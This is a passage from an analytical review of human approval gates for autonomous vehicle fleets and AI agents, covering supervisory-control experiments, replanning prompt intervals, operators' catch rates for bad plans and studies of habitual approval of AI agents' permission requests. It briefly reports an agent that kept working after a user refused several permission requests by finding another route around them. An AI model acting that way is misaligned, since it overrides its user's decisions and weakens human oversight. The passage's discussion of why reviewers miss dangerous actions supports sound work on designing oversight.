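Mitchell and colleagues used "unnoticed" broadly, for any wait that was neither a decision in progress nor a short queue. The category included aircraft that circled because the operator had forgotten to fire, and aircraft that flew into threat areas. Its large share is evidence that operators lose track of vehicles, but not that they would overlook 63% or 72% of requests at an approval gate. A gate can sound an alarm when a plan arrives, whereas an aircraft flying towards a threat may give no warning.

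The lengths of the waits are also specific to this simulation. A later paper on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reports that the simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission. Mitchell and colleagues expected more training to reduce unnoticed waiting, but thought it would remain the largest part of the wait. They concluded that the need to keep track of events limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The outdoor tests of OPS-USERS offer some support for this conclusion, since operators sometimes forgot to request a plan although they were not overloaded.

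Total waiting was lowest at level 6. It was significantly lower than at level 1 (p = 0.022), but the differences from level 4 (p = 0.053) and level 2 (p = 0.078) were not quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Level 6 had less waiting partly by design, since an aircraft that fires automatically does not wait for an order to fire. Unnoticed waiting alone did not differ significantly overall across the four levels (p = 0.144).

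Level 4 was meant to prevent overload but performed worst in the busier sessions. Its users kept asking for later deadlines to smooth out the busy periods the software highlighted. A request made one minute before a deadline had about a one in eight chance of success, yet some people kept trying until the last moment while other aircraft waited. Cummings and Mitchell add that operators under pressure treated distant, uncertain bottlenecks as no less likely than imminent ones. A planner that shows an operator every possible future conflict could cause the same problem at an approval gate.

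The timeline also drew users' attention away from the map. Users at levels 2 and 4 often flew aircraft straight through threat areas, and some tried to fire without noticing that the aircraft was at the wrong target. Users with the plain text table had to keep comparing it with the clock on the map screen, so they looked at both screens more regularly.

Mitchell and colleagues stress in their summary that level 6 led to more wrongful strikes, meaning attacks on targets that commanders had removed from the list. This is weak evidence against level 6. Only eight such strikes occurred in the experiment, out of about 60 opportunities, and the difference between levels was not significant (p = 0.878), meaning that differences at least that large would be expected 88% of the time if the level of automation had no effect. In the report's own conclusion, the highest number is for level 1, where people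 fired every weapon themselves. Three people per level were too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction. Workload had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight strikes happened in the busier sessions (p = 0.034).

Some overloaded operators concentrated on a few of their four aircraft and let the rest wait, while others tried to keep all four going. Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator who focused on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets, and another who divided their attention among all four and missed six. Two cases are too few to show which strategy is better, but they suggest that leaving the right vehicle waiting can be sensible.

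### Choosing which vehicle to answer first

Software can help an operator choose which vehicle to answer first. In the simplest case, several vehicles can do nothing useful until they get an answer, and every review takes equally long. It is then best to start with the vehicle that loses the most points per second of delay. If each review takes 25 seconds, a drone with a life raft loses five points per second, and a surface boat loses one, then answering the drone first loses 5 × 25 + 1 × 50 = 175 points, while answering the boat first loses 275.

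The choice is harder when robots can work alone for a while but may get stuck. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues studied robots that travel through a series of waypoints and outnumber their operators. In their model, a robot with ten tasks can be working or stuck on each task, or finished, which makes 21 possible states. Ten such robots have about 17 trillion combined states, far too many to work through one by one.

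Dahiya and colleagues give each robot a score called a Whittle index, which depends only on that robot's state. The score is the hypothetical fee for help at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Operators help the robots with the highest scores. In simulations, this method came close to the best possible result and beat several simpler rules, including one based on only the next one or two steps. It requires knowing in advance how likely each robot is to succeed or get stuck, with and without help.

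However, a separate score for each vehicle cannot always give the best order. Suppose that a drone has 50 seconds of useful work left on its old plan and will lose three points per second after that, while the surface boat is already idle and loses one point per second. If each review takes 25 seconds, the operator should answer the boat first. The boat loses 25 points, and the drone still gets its answer in time. Now suppose that a second drone in the same position also sends a request. If the operator still answers the boat first, one drone gets its answer 25 seconds late and the total loss is 100 points. If the operator answers both drones first, only the boat loses points, and it loses 75. The first drone should now come before the boat, even though nothing about either vehicle has changed.

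Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove this limitation for a group of AI software agents that share one person's attention. They propose a method that calculates exactly how the tasks in each pair would delay each other and uses the results to order the whole group. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. Its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask.

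Two features of Wang and colleagues' model could be useful at an approval gate. First, an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it, as a planner could withdraw a plan it no longer needs. Second, they show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. For example, if a drone has a minute left in its current sector, the planner could request approval for its next task now. With a mean wait of 56 seconds, the drone would often have its answer by the time it finished. However, the situation may change between the approval and the start of the task.

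If the length of every task is known in advance, software can schedule the operator's whole mission. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022), Cai, Dahiya and colleagues studied robots that can do every task alone but may do it faster under a person's direct control. They proved that finding the schedule with the earliest finish is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and about 296 seconds for three robots with 15 each. They therefore developed a faster method that repeatedly adds help for whichever robot would finish last, then removes assignments that block further improvement. Scheduling this way would suit a planned round of bridge inspections better than the coastal search, where nobody knows when the next plan will arrive.

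Better ordering mainly shortens the queue, which was the smallest part of waiting in the MIT experiment. Software that tells the operator which vehicle to deal with next could also reduce unnoticed waiting, but only if the operator sees the advice and follows it. Dahiya and colleagues assume this in their simulations, as do Cai and colleagues. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records where a person looks while supervising several robots, then prompts them to explain the shifts in their gaze. The paper proposes doing this when an organization first deploys a fleet, so that designers can fit the display to what each operator tends to watch or be distracted by.

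## How often the planner should ask

A planner can usually find a slightly better plan before the operator finishes reading the last one. In the simulated missions that Cummings and colleagues ran with OPS-USERS, the planner could improve its plan about every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute mission. Nobody can review plans properly at that rate, so the designer must decide which improvements to show the operator, and when. Any rule that reduces the number of requests also holds back some plans that were worth releasing.

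### Asking only when the gain is large enough

OPS-USERS normally prompts the operator when a new plan scores at least 10% more than the current one. Smaller gains add up, so they can still trigger a prompt later. For example, if the current plan scores 200 and the planner improves on it by another three points every ten seconds, the prompt comes after 70 seconds, when the new plan scores 221. Until then, the vehicles follow a plan that scores up to 18 points less than the best one available.

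A percentage threshold can stop the planner from asking about an important task when the plan is large. If a ferry in the coastal search reports a possible survivor and checking the report is worth 15 points, the new task raises the value of a 100-point plan by 15% but that of a 200-point plan by only 7.5%. With a threshold between those two percentages, the planner would prompt the operator of a small fleet but not the operator of a large one.

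The planner also has to rescore the current plan before comparing it with a new one. If a drone fails and 60 points' worth of tasks go undone, a 200-point plan is now worth 140. A replacement worth 170 is then a 21% improvement, but a planner that still scored the old plan at 200 would not offer it.

*Trade-offs Between Communication, Rescheduling, and Success Rate* reports that teams of unmanned aircraft can reschedule less, without a proportional fall in the success rate, if schedule changes must bring a sufficient improvement or if a certain amount of risk is allowed. The benefit was less communication, so the result does not show how much of an operator's attention such rules would save.

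A planner can also penalize a new plan for the disruption it would cause. Timefold, which makes software for scheduling technicians' visits, lets users fix a visit in place or add a penalty for moving it. The penalty stops the software from changing an appointment for a marginal gain. In the coastal search, a penalty of five points per reassigned task would block a plan that gained 12 points by moving three tasks, but allow one that gained 12 points by moving a single task. The second plan would also be quicker to review, because less of it is new. However, the penalty may keep the fleet on an outdated division of work for longer.

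### Fixed intervals, batches and urgent requests

With a fixed interval between prompts, the operator knows how much time they have for other work, but the delay doesn't depend on how urgent a task is. If tasks appear at random and the operator replans only when prompted, a task waits half the interval on average before its review starts, or 15 seconds with prompts every 30 seconds and 60 seconds with prompts every 120 seconds.

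Batching means collecting several requests and presenting them together. The operator has to get back into the search only once, but the earlier requests have to wait for the last. Suppose three requests arrive 45 seconds apart, and the operator needs five seconds to find their place and 25 seconds to review each request. Answering them separately takes the operator 90 seconds, and each vehicle waits 30 seconds. If the planner holds the requests until the third arrives and the operator answers them all at once, the operator needs only 80 seconds, but the vehicles wait an average of 125 seconds. Releasing each plan as soon as the operator accepts it reduces the average wait to 100 seconds, still more than three times the wait without batching.

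Batching is more useful when the requests depend on each other. Two new routes may look safe separately but cross at the same time and altitude, so the operator should see them together. A wind change that affects three drones at once is also a good reason for a batch, since the requests arrive together. A plan for the whole fleet is already a kind of batch, because it includes every task that has appeared since the last release.

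Another option is to interrupt the operator only for urgent changes and put the rest in a list to review between other jobs. The planner can estimate urgency from how quickly a task loses value, but it can get this wrong when it lacks relevant information. Suppose a drone in the coastal search is already heading for the helicopter's corridor, and a new plan would turn it away to save a little battery. A planner with no record of the corridor would put this plan in the list as a minor saving. A maximum wait, after which the planner prompts the operator about any plan still in the list, would limit such delays and keep the operator from forgetting the list, but the prompt could still come after the drone reached the corridor.

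### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings and colleagues tested prompts at fixed intervals with 31 people, who each supervised four simulated vehicles in three ten-minute missions. A green button and a sound signalled that a better plan was available about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The system withheld any improvements it found between prompts, but operators could ask for a new plan at any time. The researchers chose regular intervals to make the missions comparable and did not expect a planner in real use to prompt so regularly.

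Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed plans when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine changed about 30% of the proposed plans using the schedule comparison tool, so they were not simply approving whatever the planner proposed.

To find out what the planner would achieve without human changes, the researchers had one person complete 27 more missions, nine at each interval. This person never created a search task, and opened every plan when prompted and accepted it unchanged, usually responding in less than half a second.

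| Measure | The nine operators compared with the always-accepting operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more on average with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The lack of improvement in the last two rows is not surprising, because the planner could already keep track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Once an operator had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone followed it automatically until it received permission to fire. Finding targets required more judgement about where to look and when to search an area again.

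The nine operators did worst with prompts every 30 seconds. They searched less area (p = 0.002) and found fewer targets (p = 0.046) than with prompts every 120 seconds, while their results at 45 and 120 seconds did not differ significantly. They were busy 44% of the time on average across the intervals, well below the 70% limit recommended in earlier research. But this measure leaves out time spent watching the map, so it probably understates how much attention the mission required.

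The vehicles of the operator who always accepted plans also searched more as the interval between prompts grew, probably because vehicles with spare time search while new tasks wait for approval. Suppose an operator identifies a boat ten seconds after releasing a plan and waits for the next prompt. The task of tracking the boat then waits at least 20 seconds for approval if the interval is 30 seconds, and at least 110 seconds if it is 120 seconds.

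The larger search area is therefore partly a result of postponing other work. Postponing it did not significantly affect the number of hostile targets destroyed in these missions (p = 0.272), but it could reduce that number where targets are easier to lose. A designer who judged the interval by search area alone would favour postponing tasks even when they mattered more than the search.

### What the comparison leaves uncertain

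The 30% and 50% figures come from nine operators whom Cummings and colleagues identified after the experiment by grouping participants according to their behaviour. These nine performed significantly better than the other 22, so the figures are a reasonable estimate of what a capable, cooperative operator can add to the planner, but not of what an average operator would add.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. If the nine found 50% more targets than the planner alone, and the other 22 only matched it, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15%. If the 22 instead found 20% fewer targets, the average gain would be almost zero. The second case is possible, since Cummings and colleagues note that operators who refuse to work with the planner can make the system perform worse.

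The comparison also combines two kinds of human help. The nine could change a proposed plan when asked to approve it, and they could create search tasks in places the planner's tasks had not covered. The always-accepting operator did neither. Some or all of the extra targets may have come from the new search tasks, which do not require the operator to review every plan. Another group that created search tasks but accepted every plan unchanged would have separated the two effects.

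The evidence that human help matters less at longer intervals is also weak. The nine people searched significantly more area than the always-accepting operator at 30 and 45 seconds but not at 120. However, a direct test of whether this advantage changed with the interval was not significant (p = 0.501). With so few people and only one comparison operator, the apparent loss of the advantage at 120 seconds could be due to chance.

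### Operators who replanned too often

A real fleet cannot rely on having only the best operators, so the remaining participants matter too. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how all the participants responded to the prompts and found that rapid replanning could raise workload and reduce the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative also increased their own workload and got worse performance from the vehicles. Limiting the number of prompts therefore does not necessarily limit the number of reviews.

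The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of the interval than about the effect of ignoring prompts. Each participant tried all three intervals, so differences between people cannot easily explain the effect of the interval. But participants chose whether to follow the prompts. Those who played more video games tended to cooperate with the planner, and those with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly. None of the nine cooperative operators had military experience, which is a concern for a system meant for military use. Ignoring prompts may have caused some of the poor results, but operators may also have ignored them because they distrusted the planner or were already struggling.

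Some of the distrust was reasonable. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Changing the interval cannot fix this. If the planner gives too little weight to searching the coast, its next plan will probably have the same fault, whether it arrives in 30 seconds or two minutes. Letting the operator change the planner's objectives, as a later version of OPS-USERS did, could correct many plans at once.

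### Letting the operator set the interval

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2012), Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 operators a dial that could set the time between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All had used the simulation before, either in an earlier experiment or in a practice session that day.

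Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and only two people never touched it. Their settings stayed fairly close to the starting value:

| Starting interval | Operators who left it unchanged | Mean interval over the mission | Median interval over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

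The mean and median are weighted by how long each setting was in force, and exclude the ten missions in which an operator turned the prompts off at some point. On average, operators lengthened the two shorter intervals and shortened the longest one. Clare and colleagues describe the starting value's influence as a framing effect. Part of it may be that many people leave a default setting alone, but the designer's choice of default still matters.

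The dial controlled how often prompts appeared, but not how often operators opened the schedule comparison tool. The starting interval had no significant effect on the average time between these reviews (p = 0.466). Operators who chose longer intervals tended to review plans less often, but the correlation was modest (0.325). An earlier conference abstract, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), reports that operators favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with. This can be reconciled with the framing effect if the starting value influenced the dial setting more than it influenced how often operators reviewed plans.

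Clare and colleagues note that operators in both experiments generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between reviews, and suggest that boredom may be the reason. Maere and Clare report that replanning more often led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best interval may therefore depend on which part of the mission matters most.

Starting with prompts every 30 seconds gave the worst results for finding and tracking targets, while starting at 45 seconds led to the most destroyed targets (p < 0.001 for each measure). The area searched did not differ significantly. The rate of replanning probably does not explain these results, because operators reviewed plans about equally often from all three starting points, and the average interval they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. Frequent prompts in the first few minutes may have distracted operators from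 the search and left them behind for the rest of the mission.

Differences between the missions could also explain the pattern. Each operator's three missions used different scenarios, which Clare and colleagues considered similar in difficulty. They do not say whether they rotated the scenarios among the starting intervals. If one scenario always began with 30-second prompts, and its search was slightly harder than the others, that alone could have produced the same pattern.

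The dial let operators change the interval, which may have helped them control their workload. Their utilisation did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals (p = 0.318), whereas in the earlier experiment, where operators could not change the interval, shorter intervals made them busier. However, the later experiment also had longer missions and participants with more practice. The dial also gave operators another control to manage, and Clare and colleagues found no overall improvement in performance from it.

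### Replanning for a reason

How often operators replan may matter less than whether they have something new to add. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model of operators' behaviour and fitted it to 60 OPS-USERS missions. In these missions, the planner prompted operators when it had found a better plan, not at a fixed interval. The best performers intervened more often than the worst without being busier, partly because they spent much less time on each replan. In the fitted model, they also replanned less often per search task they created.

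This ratio is only a rough guide, because the model accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in the timing of replanning. But it fits a simple explanation. Operators need a new plan after adding a search in a neglected area, because the vehicles will not receive the task without one. If they reopen the planner with nothing to add, they can only compare small differences in score, which takes time they could use to decide where to search next.

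## Whether operators catch bad plans

For an approval gate to prevent harm and still be practical, operators must stop bad plans and let good ones through. The catch rate is the share of bad plans that operators reject or correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of good plans that they reject or make worse.

Suppose the planner at the coastal rescue station proposes 200 plans in a season, and ten of them are bad. If the operator catches 60% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, the operator stops six bad plans and 19 good ones. Bad plans make up 5% of those proposed but only about 2.3% of those released (four out of 175). However, 19 of the 25 rejections are mistakes.

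Neither rate means much without the other. An operator who rejected every plan would have a catch rate of 100% but would also reject every good plan. An operator who accepted every plan, like the one in the OPS-USERS experiment, would judge 95% of these plans correctly but catch none of the bad ones. If an operator rejects good and bad plans equally often, the review adds only delay.

### Measuring the two rates

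Mission records rarely show how often operators approve bad plans or reject good ones. A bad plan may go unnoticed if it doesn't cause an accident, and a rejected plan is never carried out, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Experimenters get around this by mixing in plans they already know to be good or bad.

For the coastal search, the testers might prepare ten plans with one realistic fault each, such as a route through the helicopter's corridor, and 40 sound plans of similar length. They would send all 50 through the approval gate in random order, with release switched off so that accepting a bad plan does no harm. They should also ask operators to explain their decisions, because an operator might reject the corridor route for wasting battery without noticing the danger.

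*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 214 people, who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three tasks contained one planted error each and two contained none, so the researchers could count both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. They also compared each person's written comments with the planted errors.

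Small tests give only rough estimates. If an operator catches 15 of 20 bad plans planted in a test, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. A test can also overstate the catch rate. Someone who sees a bad plan every few minutes is likely to look harder than someone who sees one a month, and reviewing a plan is easier on a quiet afternoon than during a radio call. The planted plans should therefore be rare and arrive during normal work, which means the test takes a long time.

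*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes signs to watch between such tests, including whether people accept more as they tire and whether they still ask for information when the stakes rise. An approval gate could record whether the operator opened the routes before accepting a plan. These records would show that reviews had become careless, but not how many bad plans were approved.

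### Why bad plans get through

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion instead of checking it against other evidence. Clare and colleagues link it to planning software whose users cannot tell how it reached its answer or whether a better one exists. The software's good record can strengthen the bias. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues cite earlier research that found people are more likely to go along with an agent's false alarms when the agent is usually reliable. An operator who has accepted 50 sound plans has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and the plan that crosses the corridor looks much like the others.

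Time pressure makes the problem worse because checking plans is slow. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a simulation in which people took longer on routing tasks when automation was high, because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. A busy operator may not have that time. Rebensky and colleagues cite a study by Biros and colleagues in which heavy workload led people to use automation even when they did not trust it much. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that operators think the plans are good.

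Operators may also be unable to judge a plan from what the gate shows them. Roth and colleagues evaluated a planning system for teams of unmanned aircraft and found that operators understood the plans but not the reasons for them. In the coastal search, an operator can see that a fixed-wing drone will inspect the inlet, but not whether the planner had a good reason to rule out the rotor drone or simply had no record of the corridor.

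Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, create the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an agent's action may require information from outside the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

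### How often people approve what AI agents propose

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of habitual approval. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment, without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A fleet operator who received a plan every 30 seconds would reach 50 plans in 25 minutes.

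An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had let through, so adding their reviews to the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. However, Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in this test, and the check would be less useful if it blocked many of them. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

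In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more closely because plans come less often and show more of what the agent intends. But they may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, so the rejection rate isn't a reliable measure of the share of bad plans they catch.

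*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people's judgement of plans more directly. The study gave 248 people an AI assistant's plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. Three plans were flawed and three were sound. Of the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% correctly distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, while 81% to 97% correctly trusted a sound one. Some of the flaws were minor, and the assistant still completed one of the flawed plans correctly 78% of the time without help.

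The other 121 participants could edit the plans. Their edits lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, but helped with one badly flawed plan that had combined two actions in a single step. The assistant never completed that task correctly from the original plan, but did so 10% to 13% of the time when participants could edit it. An approval step that allows editing can therefore do harm even when the operator never rejects a plan.

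People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants refused 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the user's tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

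| Experiment | What people judged | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Plans for everyday tasks | 3–21% | 3–19% |
| Yan | Single actions by an assistant | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 14% | Not given |

The rates in the table are not strictly comparable. Yan and Anthropic recorded whether people approved an action, while He and colleagues asked whether they trusted a plan. The rates also depend on what counts as a bad action. Most of Yan's participants approved an unrequested but fairly harmless phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, Yan's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

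Cutting the number of requests did not help Yan's participants catch more bad actions. In another condition, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Bad actions then made up 70% of the requests instead of 39%, but the catch rate was 54%, no better than when people reviewed all 18. Operators may therefore not review plans any better just because the planner asks less often. But 18 requests may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers seem to have had, so a longer session might have shown a benefit.

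Repeated requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists 80 reports in which users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. People who approve automatically may still supervise by interrupting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more. Fleet operators can also interrupt their vehicles if they have a pause control, like the one in the outdoor tests of OPS-USERS.

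These results suggest that habitual approval could occur with vehicles, but they are weaker evidence of how common it would be. The testers and participants had no real files or accounts at risk, whereas a rescue operator knows that a crewed helicopter is nearby. Trained operators also know their work better than people recruited online know an unfamiliar assistant. However, a software agent can usually wait while its user thinks, and a vehicle often cannot. Many of a fleet's plans also look alike on a map, and a dangerous one may not stand out the way a dangerous command should to a programmer. A rescue service would have to measure how often its own operators approve plans out of habit.

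### Explaining the planner's choice

Operators who don't know why the planner chose a plan can be given an explanation. Clare and colleagues cite research by Hanson and colleagues in which operators who used an algorithm to schedule several unmanned aircraft wanted to know why it made its recommendations. They thought about overall goals and tactics more than about numerical scores, so a score of 220 instead of 200 would not have answered their question.

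*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, an experiment by Mercado, Chen and colleagues, tested explanations with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant used three displays that showed different amounts of the agent's reasoning. Performance and trust rose as the display showed more reasoning, but workload and response time did not. This is encouraging for an approval gate, because longer explanations could have made the vehicles wait longer. However, choosing between two plans is easier than judging one, because the operator can focus on where they differ.

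*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied people guiding a convoy with an agent that suggested routes. Access to the agent's reasons made them less complacent, but extra information that was ambiguous made them more complacent. A useful explanation in the coastal search would be short and specific: "Fixed-wing drone chosen because it arrives four minutes before the rotor drone. Areas to avoid on this route: none." The last sentence would alert an operator who knew about the helicopter. That sentence would probably be harder to notice in a full list of scores for each drone and task.

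An explanation can only include what the planner took into account, so it may not reveal what the planner left out. Ghosh and colleagues tried asking reviewers questions instead. One group identified the assumptions behind the steps of a plan, another said what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. In the coastal search, an assumption question might ask the operator to confirm that no other aircraft is using the airspace near the inlet.

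In the direct comparison, people who identified assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered "what if" questions (p = 0.008), although the "what if" group found its questions more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the assumption group had the lowest accuracy of all. The experiment therefore only weakly supports either kind of question.

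A better display may at least save time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people who reviewed the work of a computer-use agent found errors faster with a redesigned display. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Letting operators change the planner's aims

An operator who rejects a plan may soon receive a similar one. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent found another way to continue, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. A fleet operator could change the planner's aims instead of rejecting plan after plan. Clare tested this approach in OPS-USERS with 30 people, mostly students.

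Ten operators worked with fixed aims, ten could choose one aim at a time, and ten could choose any combination of the five aims. Each operator completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The table gives the average result for each mission, with constant orders first.

| Measure | Fixed aims | One aim at a time | Any combination |
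|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 80%, 70% | 75%, 85% | 95%, 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40%, 47% | 63%, 77% | 65%, 90% |
| Operators' rating of their own performance, out of 5 | 2.8, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.2 | 3.9, 3.7 |

Operators who could combine aims seem to have followed the mission better, and were more confident. But the groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found over the whole mission, time spent tracking or workload. The clearest gain in performance came in the five minutes when the orders gave priority to finding targets. Operators who could choose only one aim found an average of 7.0 targets in that period, compared with 5.8 for those with fixed aims.

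The mission with changing orders also tested the approval of weapon release, because operators were not to destroy any targets in the first ten minutes. The planner with fixed aims could not account for this ban and kept scheduling strikes. All ten of its operators refused at least one strike, nine refused at least two, and none destroyed a target during the ban. Three of the ten operators who chose one aim at a time did destroy a target during the ban, which required approving the strike. The groups were small, but the results suggest that people can catch bad requests reliably when the rule is simple, and that control over the planner's aims does not replace the final check.

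The button for refusing a strike, "Cancel: Redesignate to Unknown", also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, even when the operator only meant to delay the strike. When the orders later allowed strikes, many operators did not change the label back, which Clare attributes to inadequate design and training. Clare had to leave this group's results for destroying targets in that mission out of the comparison. The extra windows may also have slowed the group's replies to messages, one of the measures of workload. Just under four minutes into the mission, operators with fixed aims took 22 seconds to answer a question, while the other two groups took nine.

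An approval window should therefore keep the decision about a plan separate from the facts behind it. If the operator of the coastal search refuses to drop the life raft because a ship is in the way, the system should keep the sighting of the missing boat and request approval again when the ship has moved. Separate buttons for "not now", "wrong place" and "wrong vehicle" would also show what the planner should change.

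Giving operators more control over the planner's aims does not guarantee better plans. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions in advance. The best plans, judged by target value and mission time, came from a display that did not let participants change the planner's weights, although participants preferred the display that gave them the most control. They had also considered risk and distance, which this measure left out. A reviewer can look worse than the planner only because they are pursuing an aim that the score does not include.

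### Changing part of a plan

An operator who dislikes one assignment may not want to reject a whole plan. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues built a system in which the operator can assign a particular drone to a task. The planner keeps that assignment and rearranges the other drones around it. With this system, the operator in the coastal search could give the inlet to the rotor drone and leave the rest to the software. OPS-USERS would not allow the operator to make that assignment.

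Ramchurn and colleagues tested the system with 40 people in 20 pairs. In each pair, one person planned while the other watched the camera pictures from six simulated drones. Each pair completed four missions of up to ten minutes, two with help from the automated planner and two with every task assigned by hand. In half the missions, three drones dropped out at unexpected times.

The planner did not help the pairs find more targets (p = 0.642), but when drones dropped out, the person planning made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with its help. Pairs also completed more tasks that involved flying to a single point (p = 0.041), although the difference for all tasks combined was not quite significant (p = 0.052). When no drones dropped out, the average workload rating was higher with the planner (35.2) than without it (28.9), so supervising a planner may be extra work when the original plan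 is going well. When drones did drop out, the ratings were almost equal, at 29.9 with the planner and 31.0 without it.

With the planner's help, operators still assigned a drone by hand about five times per mission, compared with about 26 times without it. One operator said, "it's right most of the time but it's not perfect". Others noticed that the planner did not account for which tasks they wanted to prioritize and did not avoid areas they had already explored. A reviewer can usefully correct such faults. However, the researchers planted no bad plans, so the roughly five manual assignments per mission could include both good corrections and unnecessary ones, and nobody knows how many faults the operators missed.

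Some operators changed one assignment, disliked how the planner rearranged the other drones, and then had to change those assignments too. A correction can produce a new plan that also needs review. If the operator of the coastal search gives the inlet to the rotor drone, they still have to check where the planner sends the fixed-wing drone, because its new route could cross the same corridor.

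## A rule for when waiting is worth its cost

If a designer can express the gains and losses from a review in the same units, such as mission points, a short calculation shows whether holding the plan is better than releasing it at once.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a plan has a chance p of being bad. A good plan gains G points compared with what the vehicles would do without it, and a bad plan loses L points. The operator has a catch rate of q and a false rejection rate of r. The plan waits T seconds at the gate, and each second of delay costs c points. The possible results are:

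| | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Released at once | G | −L |
| Held, then accepted | G − c·T | −L − c·T |
| Held, then rejected | −c·T | −c·T |

Weighting each result by its probability gives the average for each choice:

release at once: (1 − p)·G − p·L

hold for approval: (1 − p)·(1 − r)·G − p·(1 − q)·L − c·T

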